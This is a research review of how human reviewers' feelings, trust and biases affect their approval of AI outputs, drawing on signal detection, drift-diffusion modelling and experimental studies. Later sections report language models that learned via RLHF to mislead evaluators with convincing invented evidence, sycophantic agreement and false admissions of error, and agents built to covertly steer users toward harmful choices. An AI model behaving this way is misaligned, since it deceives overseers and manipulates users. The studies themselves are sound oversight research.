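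However, the example has only ten dangerous commands, too few for a firm conclusion. A reviewer who stops eight of ten could have a true rate from about 44% to 97%. A perfect score causes another problem, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a rejection to the count and one item to the total, so ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11. Planting more errors helps with both problems but may change how people behave. If one command in ten is dangerous in the experiment but only one in 10,000 is at work, reviewers will probably reject commands more readily in the experiment.

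A reviewer's criterion can shift without an emotional reaction. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Each recommendation came with a detailed account of how an assistant had chosen it, a short account, or none. The models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations in all three cases. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of good recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. When the customer reviews supplied as evidence did not name the restaurant, that gap was given as a reason for about 60% of the wrong rejections. Human reviewers might also become more suspicious for unemotional reasons.

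Studies also define a hit differently, so their values of c are easy to misread. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means following correct advice, so a negative c means a readiness to accept advice. In the paper's model, this readiness improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, so the best value of c is not always zero.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used another definition of a hit, which was detecting a theme that was really present in a set of 16 words. They showed 290 people such sets and asked whether each contained a given theme. Some participants had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore evidence from the AI without a recommendation. People who saw recommendations were readier to report a theme than people without help, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the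 design. Those who only explored the evidence did not differ significantly from the unaided group.

Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between designs, so scoring accuracy alone would have missed the change. Performance may still have differed, because each person completed only ten test trials. The shift also doesn't show that people became more inclined to approve the AI's output, because a person who reported a theme might have been agreeing with the AI or contradicting it. Benk and Miller did not measure feelings. They suggest that people adapted to the recommendation to save effort, which fits the average decision times of 29 seconds with a plain recommendation and 49 seconds with exploration alone.

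### Modelling how a decision builds up

The drift-diffusion model uses response times as well as errors. It treats a decision as the gradual addition of noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries. For an approval decision, the lower boundary, at 0, can stand for rejecting and the upper one, at *a*, for approving. The total starts at *z*, a distance unrelated to the function z( ) above. Its average rate of change is the drift, *v*. For a bad output, *v* should be negative, since the evidence points towards rejection.

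As *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* explains, boundaries that are further apart mean that a person needs more evidence before deciding, and a starting point nearer to one boundary makes that response more likely. The model also allows for time spent outside the decision, such as taking in the words and moving a finger. With the noise set to a standard size of 1, the chance of approval is:

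P(approve) = (1 − e^(−2*vz*)) / (1 − e^(−2*va*))

Suppose a bad output gives a drift of −0.5, and the boundaries are at 0 and 2. A reviewer who starts in the middle, at 1, approves it about 27% of the time. A reviewer who starts at 1.4, already leaning towards approval, approves it about 48% of the time, although the output and the reviewer's ability to read it are the same.

Bias can also enter while the reviewer gathers evidence. A reviewer might start midway between approving and rejecting but give slightly more weight to anything reassuring throughout the decision. The model represents this by adding the same constant to the drift for every output. *Dynamic modulation of decision biases by brainstem arousal systems* calls this constant the drift criterion. In the example, adding about 0.46 also raises wrong approvals to 48%.

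The table compares the two kinds of bias for this reviewer, assuming good outputs have a drift of +0.5. The times exclude reading and clicking.

| | No bias | Biased start | Biased evidence gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs approved | 27% | 48% | 48% |
| Good outputs rejected | 27% | 13% | 13% |
| Average time to approve a bad output | 0.92 seconds | 0.62 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
| Average time to reject a bad output | 0.92 seconds | 1.13 seconds | 1.00 seconds |

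Because the error rates are identical, d′ and c are too, and only response times can distinguish the two biases. A biased starting point shortens the distance to approval, so its wrong approvals tend to be quick. Biased evidence gathering continues throughout the decision and produces both slow and fast mistakes. Which bias is present also affects whether waiting is likely to help.

A biased start could come from a quick feeling, a habit of approving, or a well-founded belief that most commands are safe. A pleasant message might instead bias the gathering of evidence, by making the developer read each detail more charitably. Researchers can use the model to help locate a bias, but they need a separate measurement or an experimental change to find its cause.

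*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes that effortless AI tools mainly bias the starting point, and that a well-designed interruption would return it to neutral. Two related experiments give some reason to doubt this. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation*, researchers made people more or less willing to report a visual target. The average c moved from 0.73 to −0.13, and a bias in evidence gathering explained the shift better than a bias in the starting point. When people in *A race to belief* (2025) chose between AI and human informants, they started close to the midpoint, at 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their drift favoured the AI for factual questions and the human for social ones. Neither experiment involved approving an AI's work, so it remains unclear whether the same holds for reviewers.

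Brief arousal doesn't necessarily increase bias. *Dynamic modulation of decision biases by brainstem arousal systems* tracked it by measuring pupil dilation while people looked for a faint visual pattern. Greater arousal was associated with less bias in how people gathered evidence. A developer who is briefly aroused by the word "delete" might therefore judge more even-handedly, though detecting a faint pattern is very different from reviewing AI output.

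The model suits decisions that people make in one go, usually within a second or two. It fits an approval click much better than a ten-minute code review, during which a developer may open other files and change their mind more than once.

### The sham AI experiment

One AI experiment has combined this model with a bodily measure. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested 66 people and excluded two. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then chose which of two letters it had been. For half of the 400 trials, the researchers told them that an AI system, which did not exist, was using electrodes on their fingers to measure their stress and adjust the pace of the task to it. Some participants had read that the system improved performance and reduced stress, and others that it did the opposite.

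Both groups expected to do better with the supposed AI, and both did very slightly better. Average response times were 604 milliseconds with it and 611 without it, and accuracy was 90.1% and 89.4%, respectively. According to the fitted model, people gathered evidence faster when they thought the AI was active. They also required slightly more evidence before deciding and spent less time on processes other than the decision itself. Kloft and colleagues suggest that greater confidence may have caused the faster gathering.

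The model's starting point was fixed midway between its two boundaries, so the experiment could not have detected a starting bias toward either one. The boundaries stood for correct and incorrect answers, which was reasonable for the task but meant the model could not estimate a tendency to approve. The task also included no AI output to judge.

Skin conductance did not differ between conditions. Kloft and colleagues used it as an indicator of workload and averaged its background level over each block of 100 trials, about four minutes, which would hide a brief reaction to any one trial. They acknowledge that they did not account for emotion and recommend that later studies deliberately change participants' emotions.

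### Feeling, interface and errors together

None of these studies combined measuring reviewers' feelings, changing the approval screen and scoring wrong approvals, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Benk and Miller changed the interface and scored errors but didn't measure feelings. Kloft and colleagues recorded arousal but gave people nothing to approve, and Roeder and colleagues showed the AI's answer too late for anyone to act on it.

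Researchers could not tell whether feelings cause review mistakes just by adding a feeling scale to an interface experiment. Suppose a new screen makes developers feel less at ease and also reduces their mistakes. The screen might have made them check more, and finding problems might then have made them uneasy. Researchers would also have to change the feeling separately, for example by attaching either a warm or a flat message to the same command.

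Each developer would see safe and dangerous commands with both kinds of message, on either the old screen or the new one. Electrodes on the face could record the reaction to every command, while developers could give ratings for a random few, so that questions would not interrupt every decision. If warm wording raises wrong approvals on the old screen but hardly does on the new one, the new screen has probably weakened the influence of feeling. If wrong approvals fall by the same amount whatever the wording, the new screen more likely made checking easier.

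## How a reviewer's mood and liking for a system change reliance on it

Researchers have put people in good or bad moods and then measured how much they trusted or relied on an automated aid. Most of the aids were simpler than an AI agent, and none of the experiments used an approval prompt like the developer's. But the moods had nothing to do with the aid, so justified trust can't explain any change they caused in how people used it.

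Much of this work builds on *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of why people rely on machines too much or too little. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. In their account, people first form beliefs about a system, such as how often it has been right, and trust is a partly emotional evaluation of those beliefs. Trust makes people more willing to rely on the system, but workload, lack of time and confidence in their own ability also affect whether they do.

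Lee and See describe three processes that shape trust. In the analytic process, people reason from evidence about the system. In the analogical process, they go by its reputation or their experience of similar systems. In the affective process, they go by feeling. Any of these can leave people with too much trust or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course, and it ran aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automation too little and rejected controllers that could have helped them.

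The review also separates calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches what a system can do, from resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. A good mood that raised trust in every system by the same amount would improve calibration in someone too suspicious and worsen it in someone too trusting, but it would not change resolution. In a reviewer, this would appear as a change in criterion with no change in sensitivity.

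### Liking a new system

Merritt (2011), in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, tested whether mood changes how much people rely on an automated system. Participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with help from a fictitious automated system. At five points, Merritt measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the system, and how accurate they judged the system and themselves to be. She then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked equations that estimates how well each measure predicts the others.

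Happiness increased trust in the system and liking for it throughout the task. Liking was the only measure that significantly predicted reliance early in the task, and trust predicted it later. Neither judgement of accuracy had a significant direct effect on reliance at any point. Participants may still have considered accuracy, because on Lee and See's account beliefs about accuracy would affect reliance mainly through trust.

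The clips changed people's moods, so the evidence that mood affects liking is experimental. The evidence that liking affects reliance is weaker, because Merritt measured liking but did not change it separately from mood. The pattern also does not prove that liking lost its influence, because one estimate can be significant and another not even when the two hardly differ.

Merritt suggests that liking a new system may be key to relying on it appropriately, and that designers could increase liking by improving users' moods. But a happier user may rely on the system more whether it is right or wrong, so liking that comes from a cheerful film is a hazard for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

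Two other X-ray studies link liking to reliance. In Drzakowski (2005), *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, 253 undergraduates searched images of luggage for guns and knives, with the option of using an automatic screener. Trust in the screener and good feeling towards it increased both how much people used it and how much they monitored it for errors. This suggests that liking the screener did not simply lead people to check it less.

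In Merritt, Sinha and colleagues' *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants received conflicting advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Many made little use of either. Among those who relied on advice, people who liked the automation better than the human shifted towards it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither liking nor trust predicted which advisor they followed. The study therefore supports the idea that liking affects reliance early on, but not the idea that trust affects it later.

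Liking may matter most at first because people know little else about the system. In *The more you know*, Kraus (2019) describes early trust in an unfamiliar technology as vague and unstable, and says it stabilizes as the user gains experience. A similar pattern appeared in an earlier experiment on trust between people, which Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*. Happy people trusted an unfamiliar person more than sad people did, and sad people more than angry ones. Their emotions made no significant difference when they already knew the person.

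People may also hold attitudes towards automation that they don't report. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, measured these attitudes with an implicit association test before an X-ray task. The attitudes mattered most when participants could not easily tell how well the aid performed. Merritt and her co-authors concluded that users may be unable to say accurately why they trust a system as much as they do. This is another reason to be cautious about developers' explanations of their approvals.

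In *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?*, an implicit test showed that participants had reservations about trusting a robot over a human, but the robot's reliability still had the strongest influence on the trust they reported.

### A later test of induced emotions

The most direct challenge to Merritt's 2011 result comes from a doctoral dissertation she supervised at the University of Missouri–St. Louis. In *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, Shirase (2026) again used an X-ray screening aid, but tried to induce specific emotions: happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear. Some of the inductions worked, but Shirase found no significant relationship between emotion and either trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's general readiness to trust machines, a stable trait, strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid.

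The two studies conflict less over reliance than they seem to. In Merritt's account, mood affects liking and trust, which in turn affect reliance, and an effect that passes through two steps is smaller than the effect at either step. If happiness raised liking by 0.4 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of liking went with 0.3 standard deviations more reliance, happiness would raise reliance by only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations. A researcher would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% threshold. Dividing participants among five emotions makes groups of that size even harder to fill.

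The conflicting findings on trust are harder to explain. Merritt found that happiness raised trust, but Shirase found no significant link in a similar task. Merritt induced good and bad moods, while Shirase tried to induce particular emotions. Two unpleasant emotions can have different effects, because angry people tend to hold someone else responsible while frightened people feel uncertain. Grouping them as one bad mood could hide that difference, but it wouldn't explain why happiness was linked to trust in only one study. Shirase's result also doesn't apply to any emotion that the procedure failed to induce.

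Shirase's result is only one study, but it deserves somewhat more weight on whether a passing mood changes trust. Dissertations become public whether or not they find an effect, while journals have long favoured significant results. Merritt was also involved, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the failure to find an effect. There is less reason to doubt that people rely more on a new system they like, because Shirase tested induced emotions rather than liking, and Merritt and Sinha's study found a similar early pattern. However, that evidence is mostly correlational and comes from X-ray tasks, largely in studies by Merritt and her collaborators.

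### Happy drivers and frightened students

Zieger and colleagues varied both emotion and reliability, so their study can show whether a good mood keeps people from noticing a system's faults. Forty-eight young drivers, 16 per group, wrote for 12 minutes about a happy memory, an angry memory or a neutral subject. They then each drove a simulated automated car with two small robot advisers, one at a time. One robot was always right, while the other got one of every three details wrong, for example by warning of heavy rain when the sensors had detected fog.

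Zieger and colleagues measured cognitive trust, which rests on evidence of ability, separately from affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond. Affective trust was higher when drivers were happy and the robot was reliable, and the researchers conclude that it requires both conditions. Cognitive trust did not differ significantly. Happiness didn't detectably raise affective trust in the faulty robot, which is mildly reassuring, but groups of 16 could miss a moderate effect. The trust scores are self-reported. The researchers also recorded driving, and happy drivers with the reliable robot took over the steering more smoothly, but smoothness doesn't measure how often people accept bad advice.

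Richter, Schütze and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention*, studied what people remembered and understood of an AI's explanation, rather than whether they followed its advice. They asked 24 students to spend five minutes reliving a frightening or happy event. An on-screen robot called Flobi then suggested how much risk each student should take in a lottery, and explained how facts about them, such as their sex and political orientation, had affected its suggestion.

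Fear and happiness did not significantly affect how many facts students remembered. The difference in understanding was borderline (*p* = 0.074), and that analysis treated each student's ten answers as if they came from ten separate people, which tends to exaggerate the evidence.

Because of a programming error, Flobi gave most students a wrong explanation of how their attitude to the future had affected its suggestion. When Richter and colleagues later asked about this, 12 of the 15 frightened students agreed with Flobi, compared with four of the nine happy ones. This difference runs against the common expectation that fear makes people suspicious, but with so few students it could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers also suggest that students may have answered according to their current outlook instead of recalling what Flobi had told them.

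Richter and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that did measure reliance. People in a state of high arousal were more likely to follow AI advice that came with a guided explanation than calmer people, who preferred advice with no explanation. Keeping users calm would therefore affect reliance differently depending on whether the interface explains its advice.

Two experiments in Lammert (2025), *Human Factors in XAI*, a dissertation on emotion and AI explanations, score reliance as the weight of advice:

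weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a person first chooses a risk level of 4, the AI suggests 8 and the person settles on 6, the weight of advice is 0.5. This measures how much the advice influenced the person, regardless of whether it was good. Lottery choices make the quality of the advice even harder to judge, because the right amount of risk depends partly on the person's own taste. An emotional state that raises the weight of advice may therefore increase overreliance, reduce underreliance or do both.

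Changing an emotion may also leave the decision unchanged. Richter and colleagues cite an experiment in which an explicit nudge reduced the influence of people's emotions on how they felt but was too weak to remove the bias from their decisions. Either the emotions were not driving the decisions, or the nudge did not weaken the emotions enough to change the decisions.

### Pressure and moral choices

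Pressure is a familiar part of a reviewer's work. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, recruited 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than guessing. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. They earned 50 cents for each correct decision. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each mistake, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short text from a chatbot.

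To measure reliance, the experiment tracked how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and how often they kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, time pressure made people less likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice, but had no clear effect on whether they accepted good advice. The time limit did the most harm among people who read the chatbot's explanations, who made both kinds of good decision significantly less often. The chatbot had to justify whichever label the researchers gave it, so it defended either answer with equal readiness.

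Haduong and Smith did not measure feelings, so they can't say whether participants were anxious. They attribute the harm from the time limit to rushing. Participants took about 20 seconds per review under the limit and 30 seconds without it, although the limit would have allowed 30. The visible timer may have made them nervous, or they may have seen no reason to risk the bonus. Each person judged only eight reviews under each kind of pressure, with the AI wrong on four, so individual scores are imprecise.

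Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, measured both feelings and agreement with advice. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered alone. Another heard answers from six actors posing as participants. The remaining groups heard answers from what they believed was an AI, either without explanation or with a sentence or two of reasoning. On most dilemmas, the advice went against the answers people usually give.

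By the researchers' measure, the AI that gave reasons had about as much influence as the six actors, and the AI that gave answers without reasons had less. The measure is hard to interpret because, as they describe it, answers close to the control group's count as conformity, even though the advice was meant to contradict the control group's answers.

Participants reported fewer positive and more negative feelings after the dilemmas than before. This change did not differ significantly between groups, one of which received no advice, so the dilemmas themselves probably upset people. The researchers collected these ratings only before and after the whole session, so they would have missed any brief unease when the AI disagreed.

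Feelings seem to have mattered more when the advice came from people. In that group, 56% of the answers participants spoke aloud differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with less than 3% in either AI group. Some participants who received advice from people later described a fear of judgement, while one person in the bare-answer group wondered what an AI could do to them. A reviewer working alone with an AI may feel little of this social pressure, but may feel a lot of it if a manager can see every override.

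### After the system makes a mistake

People often give up on an algorithm after seeing it fail, which leads reviewers to rely on it too little. In 2015 experiments that Venerina and colleagues cite, Berkeley Dietvorst and co-authors found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided its forecasts, even though these were better than human forecasts on average. They also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

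Some loss of trust after an error can be reasonable, even if it looks emotional. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that trust rises after automation succeeds and falls after it fails. An unemotional observer's estimate of reliability would do the same. Suppose a reviewer starts with the equivalent of ten past outputs, nine right and one wrong, and so expects the system to be right 90% of the time. Another correct output would raise that estimate by about one point, to 10/11 (91%), while an error would lower it by about eight points, to 9/11 (82%), even if the reviewer had no emotional reaction.

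The same arithmetic partly explains why early trust is unstable. If the reviewer had instead seen 90 correct outputs out of 100, one more error would lower the estimate only to 89%. A sharp early drop in trust is therefore weak evidence of disappointment or anger.

Choosing a forecaster that is clearly worse goes beyond this kind of updating, but the cause may still be a belief rather than a feeling. People may think, sometimes correctly, that a program that fails once will keep failing in the same way, whereas a person will learn from the mistake.

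An AI's error can also provoke feelings in the reviewer while giving them evidence about the system's reliability. Richter and colleagues cite a study in which people read about an AI giving advice, and wrong advice produced negative feelings while correct advice produced positive ones. If reliance then falls after an error, either the feeling or the new evidence could be the cause. Shirase's dissertation avoids this problem by inducing incidental emotions, which are unrelated to the task, but it doesn't settle whether annoyance at the error itself does harm.

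To test whether reviewers reject an AI's outputs out of annoyance or reasoned distrust, researchers could let them see it make a mistake and then truthfully tell half of them that engineers have fixed the fault. Reviewers who believe this have less reason to distrust the system but may be just as annoyed. If they keep rejecting good outputs, and reject more of them the more annoyed they are, they are more likely to be reacting to their annoyance.

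### Guilt and frustration

Reviewers also have feelings about their own role, especially when correcting the AI affects someone else. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this inefficient. Participants reported frustration, stress and boredom, and some felt useless.

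One participant focused on answers with full marks because this seemed the most efficient way to find errors, but disliked taking points away. The participant felt responsible for the loss, since students would have kept those points if nobody had intervened. Another participant looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly, and had a better experience. This participant reasoned that too high a mark did a student no harm.

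The researchers collected these accounts in workshops and did not count missed errors, so the evidence is self-report from a small group. Still, it suggests that a marker who feels guilty about lowering grades may look for marks that are too harsh and leave alone those that are too generous. An overall accuracy score could hide this, particularly if the AI makes both kinds of error. To detect it, researchers would need to plant marks that are too high and marks that are too low, and score reviewers on each type separately.

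Frustration could lead markers to rely on the AI too much or too little. A tired marker may accept the remaining grades to get the job over with, while one who resents the AI may change grades that were correct. In the workshops, much of the frustration came from trying to redo the whole job in the time allowed. Participants thought it would help to know where the AI was likely to be wrong, so that they could check those answers first.

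## Which features of an AI output trigger a quick reaction

The markers in the grading workshops wanted to know where the AI was likely to be wrong. Without that information, a reviewer may judge an output by how confident it sounds, whether it matches the reviewer's own view, or what losses it warns of. Each of these can trigger a quick emotional reaction, but each can also be evidence of the output's quality.

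A cue carries information if it is more common in good outputs than in bad ones. Suppose 90% of a coding agent's reports are correct, and 80% of the correct reports sound confident, compared with 60% of the wrong ones. Confident reports are then correct 92% of the time and hesitant ones 82%, so a reviewer has some reason to trust a confident report more. If every report sounded confident, the tone would carry no information, though it might still reassure reviewers.

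### Fluent, confident and persuasive wording

Smooth, confident text is easy to read, and a reviewer may mistake that ease for a sign that the content is right. A reviewer could also reach that conclusion by reasoning rather than feeling, since people who understand a subject usually explain it well. That inference is riskier with a language model, which can write fluently about things it has got wrong.

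*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a common training method makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. If raters favour a confident tone even in wrong answers, the model's answers will tend to sound more confident without becoming more accurate. This question is broader than the effect of wording alone. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to present the same right and wrong claims in different styles and record how readers felt.

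Thirty-five experienced readers saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using scores based either on people's judgements of similar answers or on general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming model scored well if its program passed two simple tests.

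| Task and source of the scores | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All evaluation errors, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but evaluators approved 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points more of them in the three cases. These figures allow a rough estimate of the change in wrong rejections. Extra wrong approvals raise both the approval rate and the error rate, while extra wrong rejections lower the approval rate and raise the error rate. If errors rise by *E* points and approvals by *A*, and the share of correct outputs stays the same, wrong rejections change by (*E* − *A*)/2. That gives a rise of about 5 points in the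 first case, a fall of 1 in the second and no change in the third. Wrong rejections would have fallen if evaluators had only become more willing to approve outputs, so the evaluators mostly became worse at telling good outputs from bad ones.

Evaluators are unlikely to have made these errors by saving effort, at least for the programs, because they spent slightly longer on those written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540) and ran slightly more tests. Pleasant, easy reading doesn't explain the programming result either, because the wrong programs had become harder to read. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. In the reading task, the arguments after RLHF were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence, and consistency and evidence are normally good reasons to believe something. Wen and colleagues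 recorded evaluators' confidence but not their emotions, so the errors may have come from sensible checks that no longer worked rather than from emotional reactions.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) doubt that ordinary training would produce such a model. They found that the model scoring the answers was never given the passage, and that the model in training was usually given only a small part of it. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that can't work out the right answer can raise its score only by making its answers sound right. When they trained a newer model with full passages, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

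The critics blame the missing text for the original result, but their own check does not establish this. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the score rose, so something else they had changed must also have mattered. They re-ran only one of the three cases and did not repeat the human study. The evaluators' mistakes are still good evidence that people can miss well-defended errors, but weak evidence of how often normal training produces such errors.

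### Agreement and flattery

Being agreed with is pleasant and sometimes informative. Suppose a reviewer and an AI both answer a two-option question. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the AI just repeats the reviewer's opinion, they are right 80% of the time, the same as the reviewer alone.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that this empty agreement was common in five assistants of the time. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, one assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%. Another, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

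Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the choices that raters make during RLHF. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two, and used a language model to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's views. They related the features to the choices with this model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ*αᵢφᵢ*))

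Here *φᵢ* is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and *αᵢ* is the weight of that feature. A weight of 0.24 would raise the chance that a rater prefers A from 50% to 56%, about the largest effect of any single feature. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice. Raters also favoured truthful answers. In a separate test, people usually preferred an answer that corrected a mistaken belief over a well-written one that confirmed it.

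This suggests that raters reward flattery, but they may have liked many of the agreeable answers because the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated the two possibilities in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by having a language model grade whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. In tests, the grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The researchers applied it to three sets of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

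| Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Users of a public comparison site (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The crowdworkers mostly rewarded agreement when it was deserved. The site's users also strongly rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims, perhaps because many were judging replies to their own messages. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Cheng and co-authors with a similar overall result. In four datasets, preferred answers were significantly more flattering than rejected ones, but the differences were small.

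Flattery can also arise after the raters have finished. In the Meta team's tests of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, so an agent that remembers a developer's opinions may be a poor source of independent support for them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite work by Ibrahim and co-authors showing that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, so a friendly tone could be a mild warning sign.

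None of these analyses recorded what raters felt. Picking the better of two answers is also a different task from approving a single answer that may be wrong.

### Agents built to manipulate

A randomized trial in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much psychological tactics add to the influence of bad advice. It gave 233 people hypothetical problems, either about purchases or about personal matters such as conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. One agent was meant to help, and another was meant to covertly steer people towards a harmful option. A third was also meant to do this, and had a set of established psychological tactics to use.

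| Change after the conversation | Helpful agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| To the good option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| To a harmful option, personal matters | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| To the good option, personal matters | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different rates of harmful change for purchases, 35.8% with the helpful agent and 62.3% with the agent that had a hidden aim, but the gap is large either way.

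The tactics made almost no difference to these choices. The agent that used them relied more on those that arouse pleasant feelings, such as charm, than on guilt. The tactics may also have revealed its hidden aim. Among people who discussed purchases, 29% of those who talked to this agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who talked to the agent with only a hidden aim. However, the simpler agent could have used charm without being instructed to, so the trial doesn't show that charm is harmless.

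Most people in every group considered their agent helpful, which could equally reflect ordinary trust in an assistant or a pleasant feeling. The trial inferred influence from ratings and choices, and "emotional" in its results describes the subject of the problem, not a measured feeling. Sabour and colleagues found that people with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful changes in the purchase problems. They suggest that less confident people defer to the AI, but people can defer without feeling a strong emotion.

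### An AI that looks angry

An AI's display of emotion could influence the reviewer by alarming them or making them feel guilty. It could also act as information, since people often get angry when they think someone has done something seriously wrong.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Anger Speaks Louder?*, tested this with four moral dilemmas, such as whether to pay a ransom that would fund further violence. People answered each dilemma and rated their certainty. An AI assistant then argued against their choice in a short message without emotional language, and they answered again. The message appeared in an animated speech balloon designed to look angry for some people, in a sad one for others, and in a plain one for the rest. Of the 147 people who finished, the researchers excluded five who had misread the emotion.

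People who saw angry balloons moved an average of 0.81 points away from their first answer on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.45 points for sad balloons and 0.34 for plain ones. Because angry balloons had a larger effect than sad ones, movement on the screen alone is less likely to explain the result, though the angry animation may have been more eye-catching. Only 9% to 18% of people reversed their decisions, depending on the dilemma.

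It is unclear whether the balloons had their effect by changing how people felt. Zhang and colleagues measured mood in the final survey, but only to adjust for it in the analysis. People who saw angry balloons did not trust the AI less, and on average they only just agreed that the AI had seemed angry.

The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether anger leads people to accept more bad advice or more good advice. The researchers also assigned the anger in advance, so it didn't indicate how good the advice was. An agent's look of alarm would be a useful cue for reviewers if it appeared only when the agent had found a real problem, but if it appeared with every command, it would be like the red warning in the earlier example, which led the reviewer to refuse safe commands along with dangerous ones.

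### Threatened losses

People tend to mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. An AI's recommendation to refuse a loan may therefore be more persuasive if the AI adds that the loan would lose money.

For *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 people without lending expertise to judge 12 loan applications with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw the AI's predicted profit or loss from lending and from refusing, and a third saw how much weight the AI gave to facts such as income. The advice was wrong on four applications, twice in favour of lending and twice against.

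When the advice was wrong, people who saw only the advice followed it 62.0% of the time. The rate was 62.5% for people who also saw the weights and 70.9% for those who also saw predicted profits and losses, but the rise to 70.9% was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). Most of that rise came from advice to refuse. People followed such advice, right or wrong, 80.6% of the time when they saw a predicted loss and 70.7% of the time when they saw no explanation, but this difference was also not significant (*p* = 0.08).

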